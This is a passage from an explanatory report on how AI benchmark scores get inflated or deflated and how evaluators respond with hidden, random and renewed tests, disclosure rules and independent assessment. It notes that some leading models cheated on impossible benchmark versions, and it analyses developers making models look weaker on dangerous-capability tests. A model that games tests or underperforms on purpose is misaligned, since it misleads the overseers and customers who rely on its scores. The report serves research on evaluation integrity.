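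Pairwise majority avoids this problem for any two models, but it can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The study found a clear winner on both leaderboards, so there was no cycle at the top.

The ranking rule may also influence what kinds of models developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking models by ordinary win rates can push developers towards similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise. A weighted leaderboard might therefore serve customers with unusual needs better, even if it is easier to rig.

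## Hidden, randomly drawn and renewed tests

A developer can prepare for a test only as far as it knows what the test contains. Evaluators can limit what developers know by hiding the questions, drawing them at random or replacing them regularly. In a held-out test, the evaluator keeps the questions from developers until it has scored their models, and often afterwards.

In the earlier example with unequal inflation, a public benchmark of 525 questions left outsiders uncertain by 2.6 points. Suppose that hiding the questions means every developer needs twice as much effort to inflate a score by the same amount. Average inflation then falls from 2.8 points to 1.7, and the uncertainty falls to 2.2. Inflation falls by less than half because outsiders trust the hidden test more and so react more strongly to a high score. But good questions are expensive, so a hidden test may have to be smaller.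 With only 131 hidden questions, the uncertainty is 2.9 points, worse than with the public benchmark. The hidden test needs about 210 questions to be as informative as the public one.

### Skills that a published test leaves out

Hiding a test may also change which skills developers work on. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose. Scores jumped after the first edition, and the chapter attributes this to companies learning which indicators counted. The companies did disclose more, so the gain was at least partly real, but the index gave them no reason to disclose anything not on its list.

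Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Society needs AI models for many tasks, but the evaluator has tests for only some of them. The developer may know of tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because large developers build their own test suites. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test and calculate the score. The developer then builds the model it expects to score highest.

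Suppose a developer can improve four skills, A to D, which customers value equally, but the squares of its gains in points can't add up to more than 400. It could gain 10 points on every skill. If the evaluator publishes a test of only A and B, the developer raises its score most by gaining 14.1 points on each of those and nothing on C and D. Its score then rises by 14.1 points instead of 10, but its average gain over the four skills is 7.1 points instead of 10.

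Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test that leaves out some tasks can rule out this kind of loss. One of the missing tasks could always be so important, and require such a different model, that the developer's best choice is wrong for society. This is a worst-case result. In practice, many skills improve together, as the high correlations between benchmarks suggest, so a developer that trains for A and B may get some of C and D without training for them.

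### When a random draw rewards more skills

Suppose the evaluator keeps its collection of tasks secret, draws one at random after the developer has finished the model, and publishes the score on that task. The developer has to guess which task might be drawn, so it maximises its average score over the tasks it thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The table shows the result in the example for four beliefs about the draw.

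| Believed chance that the task tests A, B, C, D | Gain on A and B | Gain on C and D | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 11.8 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 13.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 14.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B·TV(μ, π̃).

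Here μ gives each task's importance to society as a share of the total, and π̃ gives the chance the developer assigns to each task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of π̃ that would have to move between tasks to match μ. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any single task. If the developer's beliefs match the tasks' importance to society, the distance and the loss are both zero.

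The bound is loose. In the third row of the table, the distance is 0.3 and B is 20 points, so the bound is 24 points, while the actual loss is 1.4. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is useful only when the distance is below 0.25.

In this game, secrecy helps only because the developer overestimates the evaluator. An evaluator that owns tests for only A and B can still get the outcome in the first row if the developer thinks that C and D might come up. Truong and colleagues consider a well-informed developer that assumes the evaluator is equally well informed. If the developer knows which tests the evaluator owns, the random draw achieves no more than publishing the test. An evaluator that could test all four skills wouldn't need the draw, because it could publish the full list and the developer would spread its effort anyway.

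The game also leaves out score inflation, since every point a developer gains in it is a real improvement. When developers might otherwise memorise the questions, hiding them has a separate benefit that doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken.

Economists have studied a related kind of secrecy, in which everyone knows the tasks but not how much each will count. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues summarise a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for the tasks. This can work better than any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily to him.

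A developer's attitude to risk affects how it responds to hidden weights. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort, each of which adds 1 point in coding or 0.8 points in law. If both subjects count equally, it puts everything into coding. If a coin toss will decide which subject counts, a developer that cares only about its average result still puts everything into coding, but a cautious one would rather not risk a score of zero. If halving its score is equally bad for it at any level, the cautious developer splits its effort evenly and gains 5 points in coding and 4 in law. Hidden weights therefore have little effect on a developer that doesn't mind risk, unless, as in the example with four skills, putting more effort into one skill brings diminishing returns.

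### How many tasks to draw

A score based on one random task is far too noisy for a leaderboard. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance of the score to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across tasks. But developers see the tasks after each round and gradually learn what the evaluator tends to ask.

Truong and colleagues assume that a developer starts with beliefs that match society's needs and revises them after every round. After t rounds, it gives what it has seen a weight of

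kt/(kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter to society. If there are 400 such tasks and the evaluator draws 10 per round, this weight is 20% after 10 rounds and 50% after 40. If it draws only 3, the weight is 7% after 10 rounds and 23% after 40. The more the developer relies on what it has seen, the more it specialises in the evaluator's favourite tasks.

The evaluator can counteract this by renewing its collection. In each round, it looks for a gap between what it tests and what society needs, and shifts a share ρ of its test towards tasks in that gap. What the developer learnt earlier then goes out of date at the same rate, so it never has useful knowledge of more than about k/ρ tasks. Truong and colleagues add the cost of noise to a limit on the long-run loss from specialisation:

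L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k).

If ρ|F| is greater than σ², the total is lowest at

k* = σρ|F|/(√(ρ|F|) − σ).

If σ = 0.5, |F| = 400 and ρ = 0.1, then ρ|F| = 40 and k* = 0.5 × 40/(6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4 tasks. The table compares several draws, and its last column converts the standard deviation of the scores from the formula's 0-to-1 scale to points out of 100.

| Tasks drawn k | Cost of noise | Cost of specialisation | Total | Standard deviation of the score (points) |
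|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 16 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 8 |

Faster renewal allows a larger draw. If the evaluator renews 20% of the test per round instead of 10%, k* rises from 3.4 to 4.7. Without renewal, developers eventually learn the whole test regardless of the size of the draw, so the evaluator might as well draw as many tasks as it can to reduce the noise.

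A score with a standard deviation of 29 points would be useless to customers, when a 500-question benchmark has a standard deviation of about 2. The formula gives such a small draw partly because it weights a unit of variance and a unit of lost score equally. Readers who need to tell close rivals apart would give noise much more weight. The result also depends on the number of relevant tasks. With 100,000 of them, k* is about 50 and the standard deviation is 7 points. Drawing three or four tasks per round also looks more reasonable if each "task" in the model is a whole benchmark.

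### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues simulated the game using the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used the models' right and wrong answers to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question draws on them. The simulation had 400 tasks, and the evaluator could test only four of the skills, using 90 of the tasks. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

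When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model stayed well short of the social optimum, however many there were. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer came close to the optimum if it knew of nearly all the skills and had enough tasks of its own to practise on. A developer that knew of fewer skills built a less useful model.

Truong and colleagues also ran the repeated game for 200 rounds. Without renewal, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks, whereas with renewal it rose at first and then fell. The total loss differed by a factor of about 90 between good and bad combinations of draw size and renewal rate. The worst results came from large draws and slow renewal. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks are in this position by default, because all their tasks are public and rarely change.

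The formula for k* was at best a rough guide. When the evaluator renewed 1% of the test per round, the best number of tasks to draw was about 10 according to the formula and 3 in the simulation. At 10%, it was about 12 according to the formula and 34 in the simulation, although a wide range of draw sizes did almost equally well. These comparisons also used σ = √2. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so this choice effectively gives noise at least eight times its normal weight.

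Only the skills in the simulation come from real data. The developer's beliefs, its fixed capacity and the evaluator's blind spots are assumptions, so the results show that the argument is consistent, not that developers behave this way. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs can't always be measured, and they leave estimating ρ for real evaluators to future work.

Renewing the test is probably the hardest part. The model assumes that the evaluator is most likely to find the largest gaps in its test, for example because users complain most about the worst failures. But users can only complain about failures they notice, and the evaluator still has to turn each complaint into a test. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds every year.

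### Private tests in a simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. During 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes their scores on up to 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark gives different weights to six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent.

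Dave and colleagues compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best. In the simulation, satisfaction depends only on a model's true abilities and the customers' needs. A positive gap means that the score overstates how well the model satisfies those customers.

The evaluator could use public benchmarks, private ones or a mixture. Private versions weighted the six abilities somewhat differently from public ones, with a similarity of about 0.85, where 1 means identical. This difference represents contamination, training on the test task and any deliberate changes to the hidden questions, which the simulation can't separate.

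In ten runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In 50 runs that used simple decision rules instead of the language model, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on those three and on adversarial robustness.

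The clinical benchmark shows how a private test can make things worse. Its public version mainly rewards knowledge, but the simulated developers are stronger in reasoning, because most benchmarks reward it. The private version moves some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. If a model scores 50 in knowledge and 70 in reasoning, moving 15% of the total weight raises its score by 3 points, although the model is no more useful to a clinic.

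Several checks support this explanation. The three gaps widened in all ten runs with the language model and in at least 96% of the rule-based runs. When the private versions had the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of runs, roughly as expected by chance. Rescoring the final models with the private weights reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues also repeated the experiment in three runs each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and report that the finding held up.

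Which benchmarks get worse depends on details the researchers chose. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs, but the instruction-following gap still did. When they counted only the customers who care most about safety, the result changed direction on four of the 13 benchmarks.

The simulation provides little evidence on whether secrecy changes what developers build. In the rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The rule-based developers couldn't see which benchmarks were private, and the instructions for the language models described the benchmark types neutrally, without suggesting that they target hidden tests. A private test can still measure something different from its public counterpart, so an evaluator should have the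 same models take both and check that the results agree, as *GIM* did.

### What repeated submissions reveal

Even if nobody sees the questions, published scores reveal some information about the answers. For example, a developer could submit 200 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set would score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The developer could then reverse all the answers in every set that scored below 50% and take the majority answer to each question. The combined set would score about 64% on the hidden test, even though the developer knows nothing about the subject.

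Blum and Hardt's Ladder (2015) is a leaderboard rule that limits this. It shows a developer a new score only if the latest submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 3 points, the 200 random sets would usually yield only about two different scores, which is far too little information to combine. Blum and Hardt prove that the best published score stays close to its true value even after very many submissions.

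The rule hides small real improvements as well as lucky gains, so a model that is really 2 points better than its predecessor would get no credit. A developer could also get around the rule by submitting under several names. Blum and Hardt had machine-learning competitions in mind, where a team can submit answers easily and often. Few developers would have 200 language models tested on the same benchmark, but a developer that tests many versions of a model before release could use the scores in a similar way.

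Truong and colleagues point out that the Ladder addresses a different problem from theirs. It stops developers from fitting their answers to a fixed set of questions, but they can still find out what kind of task the test contains and train for that.

### How hidden and renewed tests work in practice

Some evaluators take the developer's system and run it themselves. NIST has long done this in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. It runs every company's software on the same secret images, and often keeps the images secret even after the test. Scale AI, a data company, uses undisclosed questions for its SEAL leaderboards of language models. Competitions on the website Kaggle score entries on one part of the data until the competition closes, then use a hidden part for the final ranking.

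Other evaluators look for questions that models are unlikely to have seen. LLMEval built LLMEval-Fair from university homework, course exams and graduate entrance exams that weren't public. LiveBench adds tasks every month based on recent information. Visitors to a preference arena constantly supply new requests. A 2023 result with GPT-4 shows why new questions matter. The model solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

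The organisers of a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued in 2026 that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if evaluators never release their questions and keep renewing them. That is true only if the developer doesn't see the questions during the test. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that evaluators who test such a model send the developer their questions as readable text. A developer that saves the questions has the whole test after one run. It lacks the official answers, but it could pay experts to answer the questions.

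The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over a very valuable model. According to *Double Blind Evals*, no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading model for this purpose. The paper proposes that the developer first publish a mock version of the model's interface, so that the evaluator can prepare its questions and software. The two sides would then send the model and the questions, both encrypted, to a sealed area of a computer that neither can look into. The evaluator would receive only the overall results, and the sealed area would shut down.

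This would protect the questions without exposing the model, as long as both sides trust the hardware. But an evaluator that sees only overall results, not the individual answers, would find it harder to discover that a question is faulty or that the model has used a loophole.

Renewing a test reduces the damage from leaks but adds noise. If an evaluator replaces 10% of a 500-question test every month, about 47% of the questions will be new to a model whose training data ended six months earlier. The evaluator could report the score on those 234 questions alone, but for a model that gets 70% right, the standard error would rise from 2 percentage points to 3. Comparisons between models also become less precise when models take different versions of the test, because less of the noise cancels. An evaluator can avoid this by retesting older models on the new questions, as long as their developers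 still offer them.

New questions of the same type also don't stop a developer from training on the test task. Truong and colleagues therefore distinguish a benchmark that only replaces its questions from one that also shifts towards skills it had neglected. Replacing the questions prevents memorisation, but developers eventually learn what the benchmark rewards.

### Secret questions and public designs

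Outsiders can't check the questions in a hidden benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks and the tests. If a hidden benchmark had as many faults, its scores would be just as misleading, but only the evaluator could find the faults. Customers also couldn't judge whether the questions resemble their own work.

In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues add that secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. An evaluator that sells services to developers could shape a hidden test to suit its clients. They also worry that as private benchmarks multiply, their rankings of models will differ and readers won't be able to tell why.

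They propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and evidence that it does so. Esposito and Zhang similarly advise hiding the questions and publishing the procedures.

This proposal is based on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed test specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Outside researchers can use those studies to judge whether the test is useful and fair. An AI benchmark needs stricter secrecy than the SAT to get the same protection, because a developer's computers can record every question its model receives, while a student remembers only a few and has little chance to pass them on.

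This proposal is in tension with the argument of *Strategic Evaluation*, which has several of the same authors. In the example with four skills, the random draw worked because the developer didn't know that the evaluator could test only A and B. An honest public design would reveal this, and the average gain would fall from 10 points back to 7.1. The evaluator could honestly publish a design covering all four skills only if it could test them all, and then it wouldn't need the developer to be mistaken. The questions would stay hidden even if the design were public, so the protection against memorisation would remain.

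An evaluator can also publish part of a hidden test. *MCP-Atlas* releases half of its tasks, so readers can see what the tasks are like and compare scores on the two halves. An evaluator that renews its test could release the questions it retires. Outsiders could then check them for faults, though too late to correct scores that customers had already used. Developers could also use them to practise for the next version.

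An evaluator can even publish every question without giving the answers away. Suppose each question has two correct answers, such as "Name an even number between 3 and 7", and the published file lists one of them, chosen at random. A model that knows everything but hasn't seen the file will match it only half the time, so a score above 55% on 500 questions would be a strong sign of contamination. This method also halves the real differences between models while the noise stays about the same, so the evaluator needs roughly four times as many questions to tell two models apart.

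## Independent testing, disclosure and penalties

Even when a test is hidden, a developer can choose which version of a model to submit, how many times to run it and which harness to use. An evaluator can restrict these choices with rules. But many evaluators depend on developers for access or money, which may make them reluctant to enforce the rules.

### Rules about runs, versions and settings

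A registration rule requires the developer to report every run before it starts, so outsiders know how many results it could choose from. A cap limits the developer to a few runs. The table compares such rules in the earlier example, where half of all developers test once and the other half publish the best of 27 tries. We assume noise of 2 points, independent between runs, and initial uncertainty of 4 points.

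| Rule | Outsiders' typical remaining uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 2.1 |
| Only one run allowed | 1.8 |
| Number of runs registered | 1.4 |
| All runs published | 1.3 |
| Five runs required, average published | 0.9 |

Registration doesn't stop developers from picking their best result, but it lets outsiders correct for the choice. A cap of one run prevents this selection, but a single run is noisy, so outsiders learn less than they would under registration. The figures for registration and full publication assume that some developers keep making 27 runs. Once extra runs no longer improve their reputation, these developers may test only once, and the uncertainty would be 1.8 points again. Requiring five runs avoids this problem but costs five times as much as requiring one.

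A cap is more useful on a hidden test, where it also limits how much developers can learn about the answers from repeated scores. On a public benchmark, registration and caps are hard to enforce because a developer can try many versions and settings in private and register only the best. Neither rule affects inflation that is the same in every run, such as the gain from training on the test task.

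Another rule is to score only the model that customers can buy. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, when no model on the market solved more than 2%. OpenAI's chief research officer said o3 had used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing for each problem, according to a press report republished by BusinessGhana. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an earlier version, said the released o3 was tuned for chat and used less computing.

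OpenAI's announcement wasn't necessarily false. The results it published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI used a newer version of the problem set and probably a different setup. But if a rule had required the headline score to come from the released model, with settings that customers can choose, OpenAI would have had to lead with the lower figure.

This rule removes the gain from switching versions, but the developer can still tune the released version for the test or change it afterwards. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier so that outsiders can check whether the tested model is the one on sale without learning anything about its design.

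Publishing the harness helps readers judge how much a score is inflated, but it doesn't reduce the inflation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the code and the limits on each attempt. The model may use up to a million tokens per problem and has to answer once it reaches 660,000. A developer can still gain points by reporting a score from a more generous setup, but readers can see why the score is higher.

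Records of complete runs also show how a model passed. NIST cites researchers who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Outsiders can look for cheating in published records, but publishing the records of a hidden test would reveal its questions.

If a third party runs the test, the developer no longer controls the number of runs or the harness, but it still controls the training and may choose the third party. Suppose three evaluators use reasonable setups, and differences between the setups shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that hires all three and quotes only the most favourable result would gain about 2.5 points on average. To prevent this, the developer would have to name the evaluator before seeing any results.

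### The evaluator's own incentives

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can make. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says of the companies that "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result risks losing access to the next model, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays it.

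Payment can also make evaluators less independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee meets the second condition, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. The letter therefore also calls for funding that continues after critical findings, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

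Some of the first arrangements don't meet these conditions. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer with access to its staff and systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Outsiders can't tell how much this relationship affects Accenture's findings, so they have reason to give favourable ones less weight, even though the relationship doesn't prove bias.

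A developer can own the questions used to test its models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems, owns them and has the solutions to all but 50. For those 50, it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

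Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that there was a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems.

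Such an agreement still leaves some ways to inflate the score. A developer that has the problems could use them to choose similar training material or to pick the version of a model that solves the most. An OpenAI employee said that the company hadn't used them to guide o3's development at all, but outsiders couldn't check this. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the held-out set wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI would see its problem statements. A developer with those statements could pay mathematicians to write solutions.

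Epoch AI later compared how OpenAI's models performed on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with how they performed on problems Epoch AI had held out. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
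| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had memorised the solutions should do better on the first group, but both models did worse on that group in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point advantage on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI found that neither of that model's gaps was statistically significant.

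These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely for the two models, but they can't show how OpenAI developed o3. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which Epoch AI could check by measuring the same gap for rivals' models, whose developers had access to neither group. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. The comparison is also no longer much use on Tier 4, where OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, because a model that solves nearly every problem can't do much better on one group than on the other.

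Epoch AI published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised, even though it had received money from OpenAI. The contract had protected Epoch AI's right to publish scores but not its right to name OpenAI as its funder, so readers in November 2024 couldn't take the conflict of interest into account.

### Private models and private questions

An evaluator that owns its questions still has to show them to the model. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let P be the information that each side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other side. The problem arises when

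P_developer ∩ R_evaluator ≠ ∅ and P_evaluator ∩ R_developer ≠ ∅.

The developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator may need the training data to find out whether a model has seen similar questions, but the developer wants to protect that data, along with the model's design and weights (the numbers it learnt in training). In return for access, the developer wants to be sure that the evaluator handles its secrets safely and stays within agreed limits. The obvious way to check this is to monitor the evaluator, but monitoring can reveal the test questions.

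Some developers offer not to keep evaluators' test questions, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles therefore tested o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private questions.

An intermediary could see both the model and the test questions, and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary.

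Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove facts about its model, such as its test score, without revealing the model. However, existing proposals let the developer see the whole test. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method for proving that a developer isn't recording an evaluator's questions.

Hardware may offer more protection. Researchers have demonstrated an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that hides data from the computer's owner. The demonstration could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, but not its weights. *Double Blind Evals* describes a sealed procedure that aims to protect both sides in the same way.

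Keeping a test's method from the developer can make the test less effective. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have made the test more effective if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than developers more information about the test. The evaluator might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but it would be more independent.

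### When a developer would rather look weak

A high score can also be unwelcome. If a model does well on a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, its developer may have to add safeguards, delay the release or accept more supervision. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and benchmarks are one way to identify such models. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computing, and a developer can't lower the amount used by making the model answer badly.

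The basic reputation model can include this incentive. Let D be the cost to the developer of appearing one point more dangerous. If customers and regulators read the same test, inflation is

g* = b(V − D)/γ.

With the earlier values of b = 0.8 and V/γ = 5, and with D/γ = 8, inflation is −2.4 points, so the developer makes the model look weaker than it is. If customers instead read a coding test and regulators read a separate hacking test, the developer inflates the coding score by 4 points and lowers the hacking score by 6.4. A regulator that knew how strongly the two skills usually correlate might notice that the hacking score was suspiciously low.

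Making a model look weak probably takes less effort than making it look strong. A developer can give it a poor harness or little compute, or leave on safeguards that make it refuse questions it could have answered. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators therefore need a version without safeguards. They also mention Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine controls worked. AI developers wouldn't need such sophisticated software, because they usually know when a test is taking place and control the model throughout.

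A rule that prevents only one kind of distortion can encourage the other. Suppose that a score of 50 triggers new duties, a model's true capability is 52 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run falls below 50 about 16% of the time. If the developer can make five runs and report the lowest, it escapes the duties 58% of the time. Requiring it to report the highest run would solve this problem but raise an advertised score by 2.3 points on average. If the developer has to report the average of all five runs, it escapes only about 1% of the time and can't inflate its score by picking a lucky run.

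The same reasoning applies to the model version and the computing power. If a developer advertises what a model can do with a lot of computing power, such as its score on a mathematics test, it should allow at least as much when testing the model for dangerous skills.

### What the law and the pledges cover

Most of the new requirements for AI developers concern dangerous models rather than misleading scores. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. These powers could cover a false score in a document submitted to the Commission, but they weren't designed for scores in advertisements.

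California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A developer that hid a dangerous capability might break this law, but one that exaggerated its model's skill at mathematics probably wouldn't. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general accuses the company of putting growth before safety and cites 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control.

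Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement on audits, outside evaluation and internal controls for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not require developers to publish how many times they ran a benchmark.

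Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can remove only predefined categories of information from its reports, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

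In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons that include security and intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

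OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Embedded evaluators could in principle learn facts that would help outsiders interpret a benchmark score, such as what the model was trained on and how many versions the developer tried. But the current projects have other purposes. For instance, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

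Ordinary consumer law covers advertising more directly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about what a product does. In 2025, it took action against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Most benchmark disputes would be harder to decide. OpenAI's claim about o3 described the computing settings, and Meta called the Llama 4 version it advertised "experimental", so a regulator would have to show that a reasonable customer was still misled.

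### Whether detection deters inflation

Without legal penalties, a developer that inflates its scores mainly risks its reputation. Suppose a favourable choice of settings takes no effort and raises the developer's reputation by 3 points. If outsiders discover it, they correct for the inflation and also lose some trust in the developer. With a 20% chance of discovery, the loss of trust would have to be more than 12 points to deter the developer. With a 60% chance, it would only have to be more than 2 points. Disclosure rules that make discovery likely can therefore work even if the penalty for breaking them is moderate.

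Discovery can also come too late. Epoch AI published its lower score for o3 about four months after OpenAI's announcement. By then, OpenAI had a newer model, o4-mini, that beat o3 on the same test. Customers and investors who had been impressed by the December announcement may have had little reason to revise their opinion.

The documented consequences for developers seem mild. After the criticism of FrontierMath, Epoch AI promised to disclose its funding, and the benchmark's page now carries a notice about OpenAI's role. OpenAI commissioned more problems and kept its exclusive access to many of them. In the Llama 4 case, the downloadable model ranked far below the version Meta had advertised, and the arena tightened its rules. Branford and Kraft observe that benchmarks don't seem to have become less important as awareness of their flaws has grown. This evidence doesn't show how many customers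 or investors a developer lost, and there is no public record of cases in which fear of discovery stopped a developer from inflating its results.

Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond closely match independent results. Because anyone can run the test, this is some evidence that the risk of being caught deters misreporting. But developers may have had no reason to misreport their scores. They could also have inflated their scores by training on the questions, which rerunning the test can't detect.
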